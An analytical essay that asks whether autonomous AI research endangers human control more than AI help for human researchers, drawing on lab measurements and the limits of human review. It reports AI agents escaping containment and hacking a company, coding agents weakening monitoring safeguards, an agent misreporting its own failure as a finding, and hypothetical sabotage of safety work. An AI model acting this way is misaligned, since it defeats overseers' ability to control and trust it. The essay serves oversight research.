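# Whether autonomous AI research threatens human control more than AI help for human researchers

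## The claim, the reply and the terms they use

AI research is all the work of improving AI systems, from choosing ideas and writing code to training, testing and releasing a model. Laboratories usually call it AI research and development, or AI R&D. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. AI systems have also begun to take over other parts of the work.

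AI can contribute to AI research in two ways. Uplift is AI help that makes human researchers faster or better while people still make the research decisions. In autonomous AI research, AI systems choose, run and interpret research, and act on the results, without a person deciding each step. Many researchers hold that autonomous AI research is the greater threat to human control over AI. Others reply that a human-led team can create the same danger by moving too fast. In such a team, people set directions and judge results, however much of the work AI does. Anyone setting a limit on a laboratory's use of AI needs to know who is right, because a limit on autonomy would not slow a human-led team, while a limit on speed would still allow slow research that nobody supervises.

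### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to write better programs, and a researcher suspects that the training data contain too many near-copies of the same code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work that follows into four steps. The first is to rank this idea against others that compete for the same computing power, or compute. The second is to design an experiment, which includes writing code to remove the near-copies, choosing a small model to try it on, and setting a score that would count as success. The third is to run the experiment across many machines and watch for failures. The fourth is to analyse the results to determine whether the gain is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model.

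If it would, the change goes into the main training run, which can take three months or more. The laboratory then tests the finished model for ability and dangerous behaviour and decides whether to release it. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public.

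The table shows the same cycle under both arrangements. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

| Step | Uplift | Autonomous AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | AI suggests twenty; a researcher picks one | Agents pick one and start |
| Designing the experiment | AI writes the code; a researcher decides what counts as success | Agents do both |
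| Running it | AI restarts failed jobs; a researcher approves large runs | Agents start, stop and extend runs |
| Analysing results | AI proposes an explanation; a researcher decides whether to believe it | Agents interpret the result and choose the next experiment from it |
| Training and testing the model | People decide which changes go in and which tests the model must pass | Agents assemble the run and may write and grade the tests |
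| Release or internal use | Managers decide, on evidence they can question | Agents put the new model to work on the next cycle |

AI could do nearly all the labour in the uplift column. The share of code that AI writes measures only who did the writing, though people often mistake it for a measure of autonomy.

Real projects mix the columns of the table. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. That project was human-led in the top rows of the table and autonomous in the middle rows. It makes more sense to ask whether each step is autonomous than whether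 a laboratory is.

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed, as a red line, that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A workable standard is informed review, which requires more than a signature at each step. The reviewer must understand the work well enough to reject it and have the time and authority to do so.

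### What could go wrong, in exact terms

Misalignment means a system pursues aims or follows habits its developers did not intend. A model that learned to cheat on tests because training rewarded cheating is misaligned, even if it has no plan.

Loss of control is harder to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions from AI policy and from industries such as aviation and found no agreed one. The worry about autonomous research is that AI systems could operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. This is roughly how the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes loss of control. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition that includes any AI system operating beyond the scope its designers intended.

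Whether one 2026 incident counts as a loss of control depends on which of these wordings is used. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to do cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. This was a loss of control under the senators' wording. It was not one under the Singapore wording, because Chan, Winter and colleagues treat persistent networks of agents that nobody can contain as something more capable systems might form later. Stix and colleagues would grade incidents by severity and persistence, from deviation (some harm, fairly easy to contain), through bounded loss of control (great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort or expense), to strict loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction.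 Calling an incident a "loss of control" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the degree.

A successor is a later AI model that an earlier one helped to build. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could develop its successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that the field had not yet reached that point. Others use similar terms more loosely. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a newsletter essay, describes the "early stages" of recursive improvement across the field, as each automated chore lets researchers attempt more. A headline that recursive self-improvement has begun could refer to either meaning.

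A software intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less through better software, without more chips. Software gets the attention because a laboratory can use an improved model for research almost at once, while factories take years to produce better chips. The usual measure of pace is acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progress is than in an earlier reference period. At an acceleration of 10, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

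Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, could happen without an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities advance very fast. The workshop report by Toner and colleagues includes a "fizzle" scenario in which AI research becomes increasingly automated but capabilities still level off early.

### From Good to Bostrom

Before the technology existed, I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

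*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Good's better-known 1965 paper, which sets out the argument step by step. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Yudkowsky's quotation stops there, but Good's sentence, as given in *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

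Good already worried about the pace of machine improvement and about the machines' aims, but he did not estimate how fast machines would improve. When machines design better machines, each improvement may be harder to make than the last, in which case the process slows down and there is no explosion. For Yudkowsky, the central open question is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He also distinguishes Good's thesis from a general economic speed-up, which could come from huge numbers of machines no cleverer than people.

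Good's definition also skips the stretch that matters to a laboratory today, when AI beats people at some research tasks and loses at others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom dealt with that stretch in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He models progress with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Early on, people supply nearly all the effort. "Crossover" is the point beyond which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions". After that, each gain in the system's ability adds to the effort that goes into improving it further.

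*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, uses Google to show how far below crossover a useful tool can be. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on web searches and Google makes searching 10% faster, the company saves 0.5% × 10% = 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback loop has very little effect. The guide is sceptical of Bostrom's conclusion, chiefly because he assumes that human-level AI would either be close to crossover or be growing explosively before reaching it.

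Crossover is also different from the line between uplift and autonomous research, because it concerns who supplies the effort. A laboratory where AI does nine-tenths of the work could well be past crossover and still be human-led if people choose every project and judge every result.

### Two arguments behind the claim

The claim that autonomous research is the greater threat combines two arguments with different premises, so one could fail without the other failing. Clymer and colleagues similarly separate risks from automation itself from risks from rapid improvement.

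The inheritance argument begins with a model that has an unintended habit, too rare for its developers to have caught. If the laboratory gives it work that shapes its successor, it could plant dangerous goals in the training data it writes, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report harmful behaviour in a model it is evaluating. Clymer and colleagues list all of these as forms of sabotage. If the work isn't checked by someone able to spot the problem, the successor may pick up the habit, and it will probably do a larger share of the work on the model after it. In the outcome Anthropic describes, misalignment becomes more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

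This process doesn't depend on speed and could take a decade, but it does require review to fail. There are reasons to think review might hold up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, that developers can monitor agents continuously in a way that human staff would not accept, and that automating routine tasks could give researchers more time for checking. The same paper also lists reasons review might fail, including that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

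The runaway argument doesn't assume that AI systems are misaligned. A research loop that has to wait for people can go only so fast. Without them, the pace depends on available compute, and even obedient systems could reach dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one by one. The runaway argument depends on whether progress in a fully automated loop would speed up or fade, which researchers express as a number, the returns to research effort (r). It also depends on whether people were the main thing slowing research down.

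### The reply

The core of the reply is that the harm from fast research depends on its speed, and a human-led team with strong AI help can be very fast. A virus that spreads before a vaccine is ready, for example, does the same harm whether or not people chose the experiments that led to it. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, because each person would direct far more work than before. In Toner and colleagues' "expanding pie" scenario, AI keeps taking over tasks while people keep finding new ones that only they can do. Research may then move very rapidly with people at its centre throughout.

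Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 rated the risk from automated research as very low. According to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the rating rested on the claim that the model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers, and the evidence for that claim was mainly a survey of 16 staff. METR objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. I think that objection is logically correct, whatever the true risk from that model was.

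The obvious answer to the reply is that human involvement limits how fast research can go. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work stays at human pace, the whole can run at most ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time. But at that speed, a year's progress takes about five weeks, which could still be fast enough to be dangerous.

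The reply is weaker against the inheritance argument. A team that understands the work and can reject it has a defence that an unsupervised loop lacks. This defence works only while reviewers keep up, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. One employee it quotes describes realising, on days when everything breaks, that they no longer know what they have been doing.

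### The same line in a developer's forecast

Anthropic sketches three futures. In the first, which it considers unlikely, the trend stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy. In the second, AI development becomes substantially automated but people continue to set research directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people move mostly into oversight and verification. The last two differ in who sets directions and judges results, which is also the difference between a human-led team and autonomous AI research.

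Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards the future in which people still direct the work. The dangers it lists for that future are mainly misuse, such as mass surveillance and individually tailored manipulation. It lists loss of control through compounding misalignment only for the future in which AI builds its successors. This difference fits the claim, but Anthropic also says that both futures worry it because they would move fast and leave little time to prepare, which is close to the reply.

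### Separating autonomy from speed

Autonomy and speed usually rise together. Taking people out of a decision removes the time spent waiting for them, and when output arrives quickly and in large amounts, people are tempted to stop reading it. Competition between companies encourages both. If a laboratory became more autonomous, faster and more dangerous in the same year, no one could tell from its record alone which change had made it more dangerous. Separating the two effects requires varying one while holding the other fixed, at least in thought and where possible in experiments.

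Two comparisons can separate the effects of autonomy and speed. The first is between a human-led team and a group of agents that make their own research decisions but are kept to the team's pace, either by limiting their compute or by imposing a wait between one model and the next. Any extra danger from the agents then comes from their autonomy, and there should be some if the inheritance argument is right. In the second comparison, people keep making the same decisions with the same quality of review while acceleration rises from 1 to 10. If the reply is right, danger will rise even though people haven't handed over any decisions.

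It is hard to hold review constant when research speeds up. Suppose a team has 600 hours of reviewing time a week and 300 changes to review, or two hours for each. If output rises tenfold and the team hires nobody, each change gets 12 minutes. People still sign off on everything, so the research is formally no more autonomous, but their review is probably no longer informed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues offer a useful measure of this problem called the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Speed widens the gap by producing more to check and by raising the stakes of each decision, while autonomy widens it when people stop checking. A fair comparison should either include enough reviewers for the fast team or report the lost review as a separate effect of speed.

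Clymer and colleagues set separate thresholds for automation and rapid improvement. A laboratory crosses the automation threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. It crosses the rapid-improvement threshold when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. A laboratory could cross one threshold without crossing the other. The rapid-improvement threshold allows so little human help that it would exclude a large expert team that got there just as fast with AI help, which is the case the reply is about.

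### The questions, in order

Someone assessing a laboratory can take the questions in this order, since each answer feeds into the next:

1. Which research decisions do people still make, step by step through the cycle?
2. Where people do review the work, what would they actually catch?
3. If a misaligned system got past them, how could it affect later models?
4. Could progress speed up without people in the loop, and by how much?
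5. Would a human-led team moving at the same speed be just as dangerous?
6. Should a limit therefore apply to autonomy, to speed or to both?

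## Finding out which research decisions people still make

One can find out where a laboratory stands between uplift and autonomous research by going through the research cycle step by step and asking who proposes what to do next, who decides on it, and who can stop the work once it has begun. An organisation chart is less reliable because it lists who is responsible for a decision, while agents may be the ones making it.

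Here, a person decides a step only if nothing happens until that person agrees, and the person is free to refuse. If the agents' proposal takes effect unless somebody objects, the agents decide, and people can only stop it. A step is autonomous if agents would start something new at that step while the whole staff was away for a long weekend.

| Step | The decision to trace | Records that would settle it |
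|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Which ideas get people and compute | Planning minutes, compute requests |
| Designing experiments | What will count as success | Experiment plans, with the author of each measure |
| Coding | Which approach to build | Instructions to agents, agent transcripts |
| Running | When to start, extend or end a run | Job logs, with the account that launched each job |
| Interpreting | Whether to believe a result | First drafts of conclusions, requests for follow-ups |
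| Merging changes | Whether code enters the shared codebase | Approval settings and logs |
| Starting large training runs | Which recipe gets the compute | Sign-offs, list of accounts able to launch |
| Testing | Which tests count and what score passes | Test lists, identity of the grader |
| Releasing | When the public, or the laboratory's own agents, may use the model | Approvals for outside and for internal use |

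Some of these records need little new work. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and list the permissions their AI systems hold. The permission list matters because a policy can reserve a decision for people while an agent still has the permissions to make it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident report from October in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Someone reading the company's rules about who decides might not have known that the agents could do this.

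A division into nine steps is still coarse. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, splits the work into more than sixty tasks. It rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (no use) to 5 (end to end with little or no human involvement). The levels in between depend on who makes the decisions. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task, but a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective and acknowledges that a list built from human jobs could miss progress that AI makes in a quite different way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since used Epoch's work to describe their own research.

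### Shares of code and shares of research

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. The figure is probably too low, because the attribution misses some of Claude's code and the rest includes code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

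Neither number measures what share of decisions people make. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at two laboratories. At the first, an engineer specifies every change and reads it before it is merged. At the second, agents find things to change, write the code and pass it to an AI reviewer that merges it. People make all the decisions at the first laboratory and almost none at the second, even though AI writes the same share of the code at both.

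The percentage can also rise while people do as much as ever. If engineers go on writing 100 lines a day and agents add 900 lines of tools that nobody would otherwise have built, AI's share is 90%. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written may for this reason be less than twice as productive. A commenter on the blog adds that any "fraction of work done by AIs" has the same flaw, since having AI changes which work a company takes on. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes that Claude made to one class of software errors in April 2026. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic lists it among the work that would not otherwise have happened.

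Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, provides a better measure. It estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned a level on Epoch's scale.

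*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks, because leading is level 4, at which a person still supervises and approves. Anthropic put more than 90% of the measured work at level 3 or above and none at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3, where people make the decisions. By this report's definitions, the August figures show that Anthropic's staff had handed over most of the labour and, for about a quarter of the work, most of the choices made along the way.

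The exact number may be off for two reasons. Claude judged Claude's contribution, and errors that both copies share would not cancel out. The method also depends on written records, so it could easily miss a decision that two people make in conversation, such as dropping a project. These problems are less likely to explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided Anthropic applied the same standard in both months.

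The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic's recent speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the basis for those conclusions.

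### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published narrower figures, on how often agents complete tasks that researchers give them. According to EconoTimes's report on the November 2026 results, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

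At OpenAI, agents' success varied greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. The low rate for this kind of coding is at odds with the common assumption that AI has taken over coding more completely than any other step.

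These are success rates on tasks that people chose to delegate. If a team has 100 tasks of two to four hours and hands 50 to agents, a 46% success rate means agents complete 23 of the 100 alone. Even for those 23, a person decided the task was worth doing. The rate also depends on which tasks people delegate, so it will fall if researchers give more ambitious tasks to an equally good model. OpenAI cautioned that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

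In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still considered people central to AI development.

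OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text its agents produced. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because agents could influence planning considerably without writing much about it. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while a program can take thousands of lines.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. This ratio measures activity and is a poor proxy for research output, because an agent that spends eight hours retrying a broken job adds a full day to the agent total.

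How much a team depends on agents is also a separate question from who makes its research decisions. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. That is not far from the automation threshold that Clymer and colleagues set at half of technical staff. A team could cross that threshold and still make all the important decisions itself.

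In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes that researcher as working under human supervision, so whether meeting the target would mean the company had moved to autonomous research depends on what that supervision involves by then.

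### Who can stop the work

It is easier to verify that people can stop AI research than that they make the decisions in it, because they sometimes do stop it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which it ran training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to deploy. People at OpenAI could evidently halt work that was well under way.

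The halt was fairly specific. In August OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power going to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI found that other models absorbed about 85% of the freed computing power. If an assessor is told that managers can stop the research, the assessor should therefore ask whether they can stop all of it or only one project, and where the computing power would go next.

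Software makes nearly all the decisions to stop individual agent actions. IT之家 reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000, before they took effect. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to people. The ratio doesn't show whether those people would spot a problem, but it suggests how rarely people intervene in individual actions.

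### Testing AI on the choices themselves

Laboratories will presumably hand over a research decision to AI once AI makes it well enough, so tests of AI's research judgement give some warning of which decisions they will hand over next.

AI is already far ahead of people at reaching a fixed goal, but that skill is different from judgement. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic chose both the goal and the measure beforehand, so the result is evidence of how well AI can run experiments, but little evidence of how well it can judge which experiments are worth doing.

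Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of what to do next with researchers' choices. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course for a while. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's actual step was better. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

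Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's choice had left room for improvement, so the numbers do not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. On a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The overall result depends heavily on which moments are selected. If one moment in five were a detour and the rest were strong moves, the model would beat the researcher 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% = 29% of the time at these win rates. Detours would have to make up about 68% of moments for it to win half the time. This is only a rough guide, because real research also contains many middling moves that neither set covers. But nobody in the middle of a session knows which moments will turn out to be detours, so a laboratory that let the model choose every time would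 lose many good human decisions to avoid the bad ones. The result better supports using Claude for a second opinion than letting it make every decision.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful, since every model was tested on the same moments and assessed by the same kind of judge. It suggests that models improved at choosing the next step within an investigation. The test did not measure how well they make the larger decision of which investigation to start.

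Epoch AI tested models' judgement by giving them its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the tasks included planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise in November with six models. Again, none met the standard, not even the two that top Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

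The models may have earned the easier points in October, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it, so the 65% score doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to automation. One error from October also bears on who should interpret results. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An unsupervised agent that made the same mistake would choose its next experiment based on a false finding.

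Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks cover only part of a laboratory's work. The test still illustrates how a handover happens. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that job. Decisions are likely to pass to AI this way, task by task, without anyone deciding that the organisation should become autonomous.

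### A project with people only at the edges

The April 2026 weak-to-strong project, in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, is the clearest published case of agents making the choices in between. The score measured how much of a gap they closed. At the bottom of the gap was the weak supervisor's own performance, and at the top was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

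share of gap recovered = (result − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom)

Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, recovered 97%. If the bottom of the gap were 60 points and the top 80, these results would be 64.6 and 79.4 points.

The agents ran for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, whereas two people working ordinary weeks would have put in around 80 hours between them. Although this makes the comparison unfair as a test of talent, it is fair for a manager deciding how to staff a project, because a laboratory can buy agent hours at about $22 each far more easily than it can hire researchers.

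People spent few hours on the work but had a large effect on it. They chose a problem where progress could be measured with a number, which isn't possible for many research problems. The winning result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Its high score on the chosen measure didn't indicate this, so someone still had to ask whether the result held elsewhere.

### An invented laboratory, classified step by step

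Suppose a laboratory has 60 researchers and 3,000 agents, and agents write 95% of its code. The laboratory says publicly that people direct all research and approve every release. An assessor with access to its records finds the following.

| Step | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can stop it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Researchers and agents | Research leads, weekly | Research leads | Uplift |
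| Designing experiments | Agents | Agents, up to 1,000 chip-hours; a researcher above that | Any researcher | Autonomous below the limit |
| Coding | Agents | Agents | Any researcher | Autonomous |
| Running | Agents | Agents, within the same limit | Engineer on call | Autonomous below the limit |
| Interpreting | Agents | Agents choose follow-ups; leads read a weekly summary | Research leads | Mostly autonomous |
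| Merging changes | Agents | An AI reviewer; an engineer for monitoring code | Any engineer | Autonomous, with one exception |
| Starting large training runs | Agents and researchers | Three named managers | The same managers | Uplift |
| Testing | Agents write and grade tests | People set the list and pass marks | Safety team | Mixed |
| Releasing | Managers, for the public; agents, for internal use | Managers, for the public; nobody, for internal use once tests pass | Managers | Uplift outside, autonomous inside |

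The public position is nearly true, with important exceptions. Managers approve every public release, but inside the company a new model replaces the old one in all 3,000 agents as soon as it passes its tests, so no person decides to have it work on its successor.

The first row also needs checking. Agents run 400 small experiments a week and bring 12 results to the planning meeting, where the leads pick three to pursue. The leads can refuse all 12, but they never see the other 388, so the agents may have decided more by choosing the shortlist than the leads did in the meeting. The assessor could draw 20 of the discarded results at random and ask the leads whether they would have wanted to see any of them. If the answer is often yes, the classification should move towards autonomy. The same applies if the approved problem is as broad as "make the model better at programming", because agents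 could work on that for months without needing a new decision.

Averaging the rows into a single score would hide who makes which decisions. Agents make well over 99% of this laboratory's decisions, but the three managers might still control most of what happens if decisions are weighted by the compute they commit. People lead the laboratory and agents run the middle of the research cycle on their own, with the approval of large training runs as the only step that still interrupts them. If the laboratory raised the agents' limit from 1,000 chip-hours to the size of a full training run, then even with no change in anyone's job title, agents could go from an idea to a working successor without that approval, in anywhere from a few days to a few months.

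## Judging what human review would catch

The argument that AI help for human researchers is safer than autonomous research assumes that the person who approves a step would notice a problem with it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that automation has reached some parts of AI research "but humans remain involved". Involvement could mean reading every line of a change or just clicking a button, so someone judging a laboratory needs to know what the people involved would catch.

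### What the reviewer adds

Suppose an agent proposes a filter to remove low-quality text from the training data, and an engineer has to approve it. She might notice that the filter also removes most of the examples meant to teach the model to admit mistakes. When people talk about human review, they usually have this kind of detection in mind.

Her motives are also independent of the AI's, so if a misaligned agent had written the filter that way on purpose, she would have no reason to go along with it. But they do depend on her employer's, so a release deadline could still lead her to approve something she has doubts about.

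A human reviewer who objects to a change can refuse to approve it, take the matter to the safety team or go outside the company. An AI reviewer can also block a change, but the company trains that reviewer and could train it to object less.

Reading the filter also teaches her how it works, so somebody will know where to look if the next model misbehaves. This knowledge fades when AI does the work. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, using AI while learning a new programming library left developers with a weaker grasp of the concepts and made them worse at reading and debugging code, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

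Finally, the change waits until she has looked at it, which limits the pace of research. This is an unintended effect of code review, and a company racing its competitors will probably want to remove the delay.

These functions are worth assessing separately, because a laboratory can keep some while losing others. An engineer who takes a day over each approval but reads nothing slows the research down without detecting any errors. An engineer with excellent AI tools might find most errors within seconds and hardly slow the research.

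### Too much to read

Safety researchers have long worried that AI would produce work too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there will be too much work to review well before it becomes too difficult. A competent engineer could understand almost any single change in an afternoon, but there will be too many changes to spend that long on each.

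Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said this change came within the last one to one and a half generations of models, and that people were still reading the code before then. These two remarks don't establish how OpenAI as a whole reviews its work.

Bodkin and colleagues also measured review directly, in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. That share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, though the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally.

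Those review rates make it look as if little had changed. But the number of comments reviewers left per thousand lines fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the rest. Multiplying these by the growth in code gives a rough idea of what happened to total comments:

2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

By this estimate, which mixes a median with a pooled average, people wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, for nearly three times as much code.

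Part of the fall may have occurred because AI writes cleaner code or more routine files, or because an automated reviewer had already dealt with the obvious faults. However, the rate also fell steeply for changes with no sign of AI use. This suggests that reviewers were overstretched more than that AI code had improved, although some of those changes probably involved AI that left no trace. Open-source projects also differ from frontier laboratories, which publish no comparable figures.

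Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Human code review became a bottleneck as this volume grew. The bottleneck is reassuring in one respect, because it means that changes still wait for people to review them. It would be more worrying if the queue disappeared without the company hiring reviewers or cutting its output.

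### Working out the review load

Take a laboratory with 200 people who each review code for two hours a day at 300 lines an hour. Together they can cover

200 × 2 × 300 = 120,000 lines a day.

If the laboratory produces 60,000 lines a day, the reviewers can read everything in half their reviewing time. If output rises eightfold to 480,000 lines, they can read only a quarter of it. They could still sign off on every change, but only by reading 1,200 lines an hour, which would cut their time per line from twelve seconds to three.

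The effect on detection depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose they notice 60% of the serious flaws in code they read at the proper speed, and that every 60,000 lines contain ten such flaws. Before the increase, they catch six flaws a day and miss four. Afterwards, there are 80 flaws a day. If the reviewers read a quarter of the code, chosen at random, they catch 25% × 60% = 15% of the flaws, or 12, and miss 68. They may think they are doing better because they catch twice as many flaws as before, but they also miss 17 times as many.

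A sensible laboratory would not choose at random. Suppose a tenth of the code is critical, because it handles training data, monitoring or agents' permissions, and that this tenth contains 80% of the serious flaws. Reading all 48,000 critical lines takes 160 of the 400 reviewing hours. The other 240 hours cover a sixth of the remaining code. The share caught is then

(80% × 60%) + (20% × 1/6 × 60%) = 50%.

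So a large fall in coverage doesn't by itself make review useless, because reading only a quarter of the code still recovers most of the original 60% if that quarter is chosen well.

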